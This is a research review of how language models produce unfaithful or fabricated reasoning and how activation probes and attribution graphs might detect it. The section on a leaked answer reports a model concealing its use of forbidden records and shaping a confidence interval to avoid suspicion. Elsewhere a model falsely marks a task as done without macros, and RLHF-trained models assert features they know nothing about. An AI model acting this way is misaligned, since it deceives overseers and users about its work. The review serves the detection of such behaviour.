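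Resistant responses are easy to recognise once the model has finished, because the answer doesn't match the hint. Motivated and aligned responses are harder to tell apart because they look the same on the surface. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and asked it to estimate whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes run before the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. Probes run afterwards did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

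In one example, Qwen answered an ARC-Challenge question with A, then switched to B when a metadata tag marked B as correct. In its reasoning, it defended B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as unmotivated, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954 for being motivated.

The comparison favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labelled responses, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. Comparing the probes with a text classifier trained on the same labels would be fairer. The probes found information that GPT-5-nano missed, but the results don't show how much of it a better model could find in the text.

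### What a changed answer establishes

The labels record only whether the answer changed. Among responses that give the hinted answer, separating motivated from aligned ones therefore means determining whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. A probe could do that without detecting anything about how the model reasoned.

A probe might be detecting whether the hinted option is correct. To see how large this effect could be, suppose a hypothetical model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows correct and incorrect hints equally often. In aligned responses, the hinted option is then correct 80% of the time. In motivated responses, it is correct only about 7% of the time, because most options the model hadn't already chosen are wrong. A detector that used only the hint's correctness would have an AUC of 0.87. GPT-5-nano could use the same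 shortcut by solving the question itself. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Testing the probes only on incorrect hints would show how much their performance depends on this shortcut.

Ordinary instability is a smaller concern. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which removes random variation, but any change to a prompt can still alter an answer. If that explained most of the switches, many would land on options the hint hadn't mentioned. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that such switches were uncommon.

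A motivated label also doesn't mean that the model was unable to answer. It gave some answer without the hint, which may have been confident, hesitant or a guess. The label doesn't always mean that the reasoning is fabricated either, since a hint might lead the model to examine an option it had overlooked and find good reasons for it. Conversely, an aligned response can still contain steps that the model built backward from the hint, if it would have reached the same option on its own. The paired test can't detect those steps, because the answer is the same with and without the hint.

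The multiple-choice format also limits the results. To follow a hint of B, a model only has to choose B and write something in its favour, whereas in the cosine problem it had to work out an intermediate value that would lead to the user's number. A probe trained on multiple-choice responses may have learned nothing that would identify an invented value like 0.8.

### Whether hints work best where the model is unsure

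The datasets differed in how easily hints changed the answers. AQuA had the most resistant responses, while motivated responses were much more common in CommonsenseQA. A model can work through an algebra problem and get a definite result, but a commonsense question often has several defensible options. This suggests hints work best when the model is unsure. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and comparing them doesn't measure the model's uncertainty on any one question.

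Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured it directly. They asked seven models each question many times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that chose option a. If the model always gives the same answer, H is 0. If it splits evenly between two options, H is 1. In a separate conversation, they let the model choose an answer, suggested a randomly selected wrong option and asked whether it wanted to switch. The table gives the percentage of switches, first for questions with H = 0 and then for those with H above 0.

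| Questions | Average of seven models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.9 → 48.2 | 16.6 → 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 → 35.1 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 9.8 → 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 → 37.6 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 5.5 → 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 → 29.9 | 10.0 → 53.6 | 13.9 → 29.9 |

Uncertainty clearly makes a difference, but how much varies widely between models and subjects. Even when a model had given the same answer in every sample, it often abandoned that answer after the suggestion. A detector of internal uncertainty would miss those cases. The suggestion came after the model had answered, so these results may not apply exactly to a hint in the original prompt.

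Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested hints in the prompt on three small reasoning models. They added a sentence saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought the answer was a particular option. For each of 800 combinations of question and hinted option per model, they sampled 200 or 500 answers with and without the hint. They measured its effect in log-odds, which for a probability p are

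log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The hint raised the log-odds of the hinted option by roughly the same amount on average wherever the model chose that option between 10% and 90% of the time without the hint. By this measure, the hint had no greater effect when the model was unsure.

The two findings are compatible because the same shift in log-odds changes some probabilities more than others. For example, a shift of 2 would raise an option at 1% to only 7% and one at 90% to 98.5%, but it would raise an option at 27% to 73%, making it the model's usual answer. Even a constant shift would therefore change uncertain answers more easily. The actual shift varied considerably between questions, however, and the questions on which the dog had a large influence were mostly the same ones on which the friend did.

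This study also tests whether following the hint could be reasonable. If a source picks the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random, its suggestion should change the log-odds by

ln(3r / (1 − r)).

At r = 0.25, the source is only guessing, so the shift should be zero, and below that it should be negative. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that the source was right 25% of the time, or never, and both models still moved substantially towards its answer. They did move away from an option when told in the hint that it was *not* the answer. Sensible deference to a better-informed source can't explain this pattern.

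Some of this influence was visible. One Qwen chain included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition", which is poor reasoning but correctly identifies where the answer came from. There is less evidence about concealed influence. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning is more common on questions where the model's initial belief is weak.

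### Sentences that commit the model to agreeing

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) ruled out, as far as possible, that models answered wrongly because they couldn't solve the questions. He asked four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each science question 10 times without pressure and kept only the questions that a model got right more than half the time. He then put each remaining question at the end of a five-turn conversation in which the user shared personal concerns and finally suggested a wrong answer. Suggesting a wrong answer without the rest of the conversation usually didn't change these models' answers.

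To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko stopped the reasoning before and after each sentence and let the model finish 20 times from each point:

importance = (share correct without the sentence) − (share correct with it)

He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if this difference was at least 0.5. In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that tidal waves, rather than earthquakes and volcanoes, occur at plate boundaries. The model favoured the correct answer until its fifth sentence, which cited the village as a reason to agree with the user.

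For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, 87% of the responses that gave in to the user contained such an anchor. The bad argument in these chains seems to have helped produce the bad answer. If the model had settled on its answer first and then written a justification, cutting one sentence wouldn't usually bring back the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which classified the anchors, put 41% of them in a category for plausible but false reasoning.

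Duszenko also trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55% to 68% (guessing gives 50%) and rose to 73–78% at the anchor. He concludes that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy, which instead builds up during the reasoning. That fits the Llama-based model, where probe accuracy rose from 55.1% to 72.9%. It fits the smallest model less well, where accuracy was already 68.3% before the reasoning and reached only 76.8%. Together with Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, these results suggest that the prompt often creates a tendency to agree, which the written reasoning can strengthen.

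He also compared the probe, which reads activations, with a trained text classifier, a comparison missing from Mirtaheri and Belkin's study. Whether activations had an advantage over text depended on the model. On a broader set of anchors, with a threshold of 0.2, the probe beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 15.2 percentage points in the Llama-based model. The two were about equal in one Qwen-based model, and the text classifier won by 8.7 points in Falcon-H1R.

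### Rationalisation without a hint

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately supplied an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar behaviour on ordinary questions by asking each one in two forms. For example, they asked whether film X came out later than film Y, and whether Y came out later than X. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. A model that keeps answering yes to both must be getting at least one wrong, and its reasoning may show how it justified the contradiction.

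They tested 15 models and a pretrained baseline on 4,834 such pairs, with 10 responses per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of comparison, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the cosine study, had 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

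Some chains of thought changed the standard of comparison. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared latitudes and correctly answered no. When the researchers reversed the question, it often argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again.

In other chains, the model changed the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, nearly always answered yes when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and also when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 each time but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999, depending on which made the answer yes. When asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model without extended reasoning said it didn't have that information. With extended reasoning, it gave dates from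 1987 to 2013. This closely resembles the hinted cosine example, except that no user supplied the conclusion.

A larger reasoning budget slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful pairs. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one response without a clear answer on 27.1% of questions, often because it lacked the information, compared with 6.5% at 64,000 tokens. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs at the larger budget included a question that had sometimes gone unanswered at the smaller one. Allowing models to answer "N/A" lowered the rate for some, including Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 7.42% to 4.76%), but slightly raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

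The test relies on behaviour alone, and its results could arise without fabrication. Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts and reason from them to a different conclusion. That can't explain the pairs in which the model kept its facts and changed only its argument. Among the models with enough cases to analyse, these made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found some internal evidence. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before any reasoning, how often the model would answer yes to a given type of comparison. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation on types it hadn't seen. That figure is probably optimistic because they picked the probe from many layers and token positions. They also didn't test whether changing the signal it uses changes the model's answers.

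The same study found invented justifications in answers to hard math problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The answer was correct, but the chain of thought contained no such examination.

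### Covering up a leaked answer

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case from actual work with the model in which the answer came from an accidental leak rather than from a user or a built-in leaning. In an internal coding session, an earlier version of the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer, 0.917, appeared in the results. The model submitted that value without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

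A confidence interval is supposed to express how uncertain an estimate is. Here, unlike in the cosine problem, the model already had the exact figure and invented an interval that would look like the result of an honest estimate.

Anthropic examined the model's activations at each stage. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the broad search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. When the model reasoned that it hadn't meant to see the answer, features related to rationalising theft and to "just following orders" were active. When it chose the interval, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. A second tool, an activation verbaliser that summarises activations in ordinary language, described this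 choice as a way to cheat while keeping deniability.

The card doesn't report any intervention on these features for this episode, so the features show what the model represented but not what caused the cover-up. Some of them may have responded to the words of the plan, which the model had written openly. Anyone who read the reasoning could have caught the deception without examining the model's internals, although the submitted result alone would not have revealed it. Anthropic describes such cover-ups as rare and says it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

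The card contains a better example of a motive missing from the model's text. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable stating that it had not. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser described the variable as a signal to potential checkers. Anthropic did not test whether this internal state affected what the model wrote.

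## Comparing internal uncertainty with the confidence of the text

A model that writes "Using a calculator" before a guess sounds certain. To show that it was less certain than it sounded, an investigator has to measure its internal uncertainty. Researchers do this in several ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

### Four measures of one guessed digit

Suppose a model has written "Using a calculator, cos(23423) ≈ 0." and must produce the next digit. If its only information is how the cosines of random angles are distributed, it gives 9 a probability of 29% and every other digit 12% or less. The model writes 9, even though the entropy of this distribution is 3.1 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten equally likely digits.

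| Measure | Result for the guessed 9 |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 29% for the digit, with the rest spread widely |
| Variation among repeated answers | None if the model always takes the most likely token, a lot if it samples at random from its probabilities |
| A probe's estimate that the digit is correct | About 29%, if the probe is accurate |
| Confidence expressed in words | Close to certainty, because the text claims a calculator reading |

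Running the model repeatedly may not reveal the guess. If the model always takes the most likely token, it writes 9 in every run, as a model that had calculated the digit would.

Next-token probabilities can also be misleading. A model may split its probability between starting an answer with "Paris" and starting it with "The capital", even when it has no uncertainty about the city. In the hinted cosine response, the user's suggested answer made the 8 more predictable, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had no more information about the cosine.

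*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with semantic entropy, which avoids counting differences in wording as doubt. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. The entropy is still 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

They define the confidence of the text from the reader's point of view. If P is the claim, U the model's wording and C the context, then

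verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C),

where Pr is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model estimates the score. By this definition, a flat statement can convey a lot of confidence without words such as "certainly".

### Correctness information that the answer doesn't use

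Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, searched models' activations for information about their errors that their output does not reveal. They let four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, marked the answers as correct or incorrect, and trained linear probes to predict the marks from the activations. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for two of the models.

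| Model and task | Best score from output probabilities | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
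| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The activations at the answer therefore contain information beyond the output probabilities, although they add little for Llama on trivia and maths. Asking the models whether their own answers were true gave AUCs of only 0.40 to 0.74.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of their ten datasets and tested it on another, the probe usually scored above chance but rarely beat a method that used only the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

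In another experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on trivia, pronouns and maths. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. These gains were large partly because the model usually got such questions wrong, which left more room for improvement. Still, the model had produced the right answer at least once, and its activations helped the probe identify it. The probe was trained on labelled examples, so this doesn't show that the model itself could have used the information.

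Probes detected some errors much better than others. Their AUCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model would give more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

### A direction that controls how certain the text sounds

Ji and colleagues looked for what makes a model's text sound certain or uncertain. They gave three open models trivia questions and a prompt that encouraged the models to express uncertainty, then ranked the answers by verbal uncertainty. They took the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted means, as Cox and colleagues did, to get a direction w that points from the questions with the most certain answers towards those with the most uncertain.

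Adding w to the activations made the answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found using one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The uncertainty expressed in the text was often only weakly correlated with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.05 on PopQA, another factual question set. Part of this mismatch comes from refusals. If a model refuses a question every time, its text is very uncertain but its semantic entropy is low, because all the refusals mean the same thing. Llama refused 42.8% of the PopQA questions, which may explain much of the low correlation.

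The researchers then used w to adjust answers that sounded too certain. The further a question's verbal uncertainty fell below its semantic entropy, with both on the same scale, the more of w they added. Averaged over three sets of questions, the share of responses in which Llama 3.1 8B confidently gave a wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, and the share of correct responses fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Of the 10.1-point drop in confident errors, 6.7 points came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, mainly because it refused more often. The other 3.4 points came from the model hedging more of its wrong answers.

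Random directions also reduced confident errors, though by less than w did. On TriviaQA the reduction was 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for w, so little of that improvement depended on w. The direction clearly mattered on the other two sets, where random directions gave reductions of only 5.0 and 4.9 points, compared with 14.0 and 12.1 for w. A model could express more doubt without any new information about the answer.

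### How a model produces a stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten options, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities. A model might assess its answer before it reaches such a request, or only then.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how models produce the confidence they state, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. Steering the activations at the line break straight after the answer, in layers 21 to 25, changed the confidence that the model later stated. Steering at the colon just before the stated confidence worked best in layers 30 to 35. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence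 fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

They also stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer. This had no more effect than blocking its attention to an irrelevant position. Gemma therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve that assessment later.

This assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite the extra information, stated confidence predicted correct answers slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

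The timing of this assessment could matter for fabricated reasoning. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also assesses an answer only after finishing it, it had not yet assessed −0.8939 when it wrote "Using a calculator". It might have done so a line later, when it multiplied the number by 5, but nobody had asked for its assessment.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had rated highly. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured the change in

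score = (mean logit of high ratings) − (mean logit of low ratings).

A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting it into a probability. The score compared the logits of high confidence ratings, from 70 to 99, with those of low ones, from 0 to 30. The researchers focused on cases where replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one sharply lowered the score, meaning that the model favoured higher ratings for its own mistake. They traced the difference to a small group of attention heads and MLPs, mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the original score.

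Steering this group brought the ratings much closer to the models' accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But ratings can match accuracy on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 20% of questions right and rates every answer at 20% has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between each rating and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The steered Llama scored 0.161, so steering may have pushed nearly all its ratings down to its average accuracy. A weaker steering setting gave a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.146.

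Other research suggests that correctness and stated confidence are partly separate inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that predicted correctness with AUCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence was close to useless. It also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that the directions for correctness and stated confidence are at right angles, so moving the activations along one would not change a linear readout of the other.

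### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth, the central idea in Frankfurt's account. They compare a model's claims with its beliefs across many statements. Let p be the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where

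r = [(mean p when y = 1) − (mean p when y = 0)] / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements that the model claims are true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

If a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in four statements and claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it reverses all four claims, r becomes −0.95, but the index is still 0.05 because consistent lies also depend on the model's beliefs. If it claims that only the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 are true, r is 0 and the index is 1.

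Liang and colleagues measure belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the statement and taking the probability of the first token of its response. This probability comes from a separate prompt, so it may not reflect the model's internal state when it made the claim. The formula fails when a model claims that every statement is true, because there are no claims of falsehood to compare, even though such a model could be completely indifferent to the truth. It also cannot diagnose a single response, such as the cosine one, because a correlation needs many cases.

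The researchers used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. Their version rewarded immediate user satisfaction in a simulated shop. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's responses claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted, and how often they said this was unknown.

| What the model had been told | Claims the product has the feature, before → after RLHF | Says it is unknown, before → after RLHF |
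|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues think training changed the model's tendency to report its beliefs much more than the beliefs themselves. The middle row is closest to fabricated reasoning, because the model had no information and usually made a positive claim anyway.

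### Answer thrashing

A model can also work out the right answer and write a different one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly worked out from −½S = −12 that the area S was 24, but kept writing 48. It noticed the mistake repeatedly, complained in capital letters and wrote that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as the answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

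The answer key for the problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. An attribution graph traced this answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on a token from the problem statement. Its output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48. Anthropic thinks the model had memorised the wrong answer. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku with the cosine, it also had the right one.

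The conflict was easy to see even in the final response because the derivation still led to 24. If the model had altered a step to reach 48, it would have produced motivated reasoning that a reader could miss.

Features that Anthropic associates with panic and with admitting slips were active in many thrashing episodes, and a frustration feature was active in some. These features are poor measures of uncertainty. The panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought with no distress in the text. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and every approach reduced to I = I, so it can't be used to tell whether the model has two answers or none.

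Some of the features may only be responding to the emotional language. In separate research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found emotion-related representations that affect the model's behaviour. But Anthropic's analysis of answer thrashing doesn't describe any intervention on the panic or frustration features, so their effect on the answer is unknown.

Anthropic examined the behaviour again in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of that analysis, the behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less frequent than in Opus 4.6. In one example, the model kept writing 81.0 mW although its reasoning favoured 405 or 810 mW. In another, it repeatedly wrote the wrong variable name in a program. The model usually recovered eventually.

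Newer models still guess confidently. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The model also made up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

### Why confident fabrication happens

One possible explanation is that the model has no usable signal that it is guessing. This has some support from Orgad and colleagues, who found errors hardest to identify when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Such repetition looks like knowledge, and the model's activations may too. However, their probes had to separate these consistent errors from other kinds of error as well as from correct answers, so the low AUCs don't show that a signal of correctness was missing. The explanation also fits poorly with scattered guesses, which the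 probes identified well. A guessed cosine digit may be a guess of this kind if the model spreads its probability over many digits.

There is better evidence that a model often has an internal signal that its text doesn't express. The probe in Orgad and colleagues' study could pick out right answers that the model seldom gave, and Ji and colleagues could make a model's text more hesitant by changing a single direction. The signal and the text aren't completely separate, because Gemma's stated confidence did help predict whether it was right. A model may therefore express more of its uncertainty when asked than when writing an ordinary solution. Most of this evidence comes from short factual answers and may not apply to a calculation in the middle of a long chain of thought.

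Training could explain why a model's text sounds confident when its internal signal indicates uncertainty. If people prefer a fluent answer to an admission of ignorance, rewarding their preferences will teach the model to give fluent answers even when it doesn't know. The shopping experiment is the most direct evidence. When the model had no information, training reduced its admissions of ignorance from 62.3% to 9.7%. But the experiment used small models and rewarded immediate satisfaction, whereas companies also train their models to be honest. During the training of Opus 4.6, features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of whether the model is honest when it doesn't know an answer. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that chat training also helped Gemma decline questions about unknown names. The effect of training therefore depends on what it rewards,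 and it can be strong. In answer thrashing, a wrong answer key apparently led the model to override its own correct calculation.

The training explanation is compatible with either of the others. Training could weaken the link between an existing uncertainty signal and the text, or reward confident answers where no signal exists. For short factual answers, the evidence favours the view that a signal exists but the text only partly reflects it. For the invented cosine, nobody has published the measurements needed to choose between these explanations.

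### Why uncertainty does not show deceit

A liar believes that what he says is false, which is different from having low confidence in it. In the worked example, the model gave 9 a probability of only 29%, but no other digit was more probable. Liang and colleagues' correlation reflects this difference, since r is near 0 for claims made without regard to belief and near −1 for systematic lying.

The false statement about a calculator is separate from the claim about the digit, so a probe that detects doubt about the digit doesn't show that the model was being deceitful about the calculator. To call that statement deceit, an investigator would need evidence that the model represented it as false and that this representation contributed to a misleading response.

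The doubt may not affect the text. Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's confidence from positions where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence it stated. An investigator could test for a connection by strengthening the signal of doubt and checking whether the model stops claiming to have used a calculator. If it did, that would show only that doubt influences the claim. To show that the model was trying to mislead, the investigator would also need evidence that it takes the reader into account, for example that it makes the claim less often when told that the reader will check its tool records.

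## Building and testing a detector that reads activations

Lindsey and colleagues needed attribution graphs, interventions and several altered prompts to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made up the value of a cosine. Nobody can repeat that analysis for every response a model writes. A practical detector would have to compute a score automatically, and its builder would have to show that the score tracks fabrication rather than something that often accompanies it, such as problem difficulty.

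### What to flag and what to read

A detector can score a single step, a whole chain of thought or the final answer. Scoring steps fits the definition of fabricated reasoning best, since a response may contain an invented cosine followed by a correct multiplication. But someone has to label thousands of steps, and false alarms accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an honest chain of 20 steps is

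1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Scoring the whole chain of reasoning takes only one label per response, but a flag on a 40-step chain doesn't show which steps were fabricated. A score for the final answer usually predicts only whether the answer is right, so it would miss fabricated reasoning behind a lucky guess.

The builder also has to choose what the detector reads. A single activation vector takes little compute to read but may come from the wrong token. An attribution graph covers more of the computation but takes far more compute. The builder then has to compare the detector with simpler methods, such as one based on the model's output probabilities or a classifier that uses only the text. If the text classifier does equally well, there is no reason to read activations.

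### Wrong, unfaithful and fabricated

Labeling the data is the hardest part of building a detector, because the detector learns whatever distinction the labels make. Reasoning can be wrong, unfaithful or fabricated, and these categories overlap but are not the same.

| Response | Wrong | Unfaithful | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes a carrying error and gets 398 for 17 × 24 | Yes | No | No |
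| A hint makes the model reconsider an option, and it finds real reasons for it but never mentions the hint | No | Yes | No |
| The model invents a calculator reading, which is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model invents a calculator reading, which happens to be right | No | Yes | Yes |

Each way of producing labels fails to distinguish some of these rows. Checking steps against correct values gives the carrying error and the wrong calculator reading the same label, and marks the lucky one as correct. Human readers notice contradictions and leaps, but they can't see that a plausible number has no calculation behind it. Paired prompts, which Mirtaheri and Belkin used to label responses for their probes, show whether a hint changed the answer, but a hint can do that without the model inventing a step. Interventions on the model come closest to establishing fabrication, but they take too long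 to produce thousands of labels.

### Classifying steps by their attribution graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on attribution graphs so that people don't have to read the graphs themselves. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), scores one reasoning step at a time.

For each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using more readable features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once. With the transcoders in place, they computed an attribution graph at the last token of each written step and kept only the parts that most influenced the output.

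The researchers then reduced each graph to a list of numbers. These include how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active, how densely they connect, the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. It has no information about what any feature means.

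The steps came from true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and the GSM8K word problems. For the two generated sets of expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check both produced it. They also discarded every step after the first mistake in each chain, because a later step may be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Human annotators had disagreed mostly about such steps.

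The table gives AUCs and the share of correct steps that the classifier flags as errors when its threshold is set to catch 95% of actual errors.

| Steps | Share that are wrong | Linear probe | Best other method | CRV | False alarms when CRV catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
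| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, particularly in arithmetic, but their advantage over probes is less certain. The linear probe read the average activation over a step, and on two of the three sets it worked best at the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. Orgad and colleagues' probes, which judged final answers instead of steps, worked best at the exact answer tokens, so a probe in a better position might have narrowed the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried the last token of each step, but this worked slightly worse than averaging.

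The detector depends less on the structure of the graph than on the strength and influence of individual features. Removing the numbers that describe the graph's connections lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those that describe the features lowered it to 0.88.

The researchers also computed the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. The AUC fell only to 0.86 on arithmetic and stayed at 0.70 on word problems. Part of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, and it could simply reflect that a hard step is coming up. In the cosine study, by contrast, the graph explained the suspicious digit itself.

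The classifier transfers poorly between tasks. On word problems, it had an AUC of 0.57 after training on arithmetic, and after training on true-or-false expressions it had 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three sets did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems. So a single detector can cover several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each, but an auditor can't count on it to detect a new kind.

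Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to find errors they could repair. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7. The graph showed a strongly active multiplication feature. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature.

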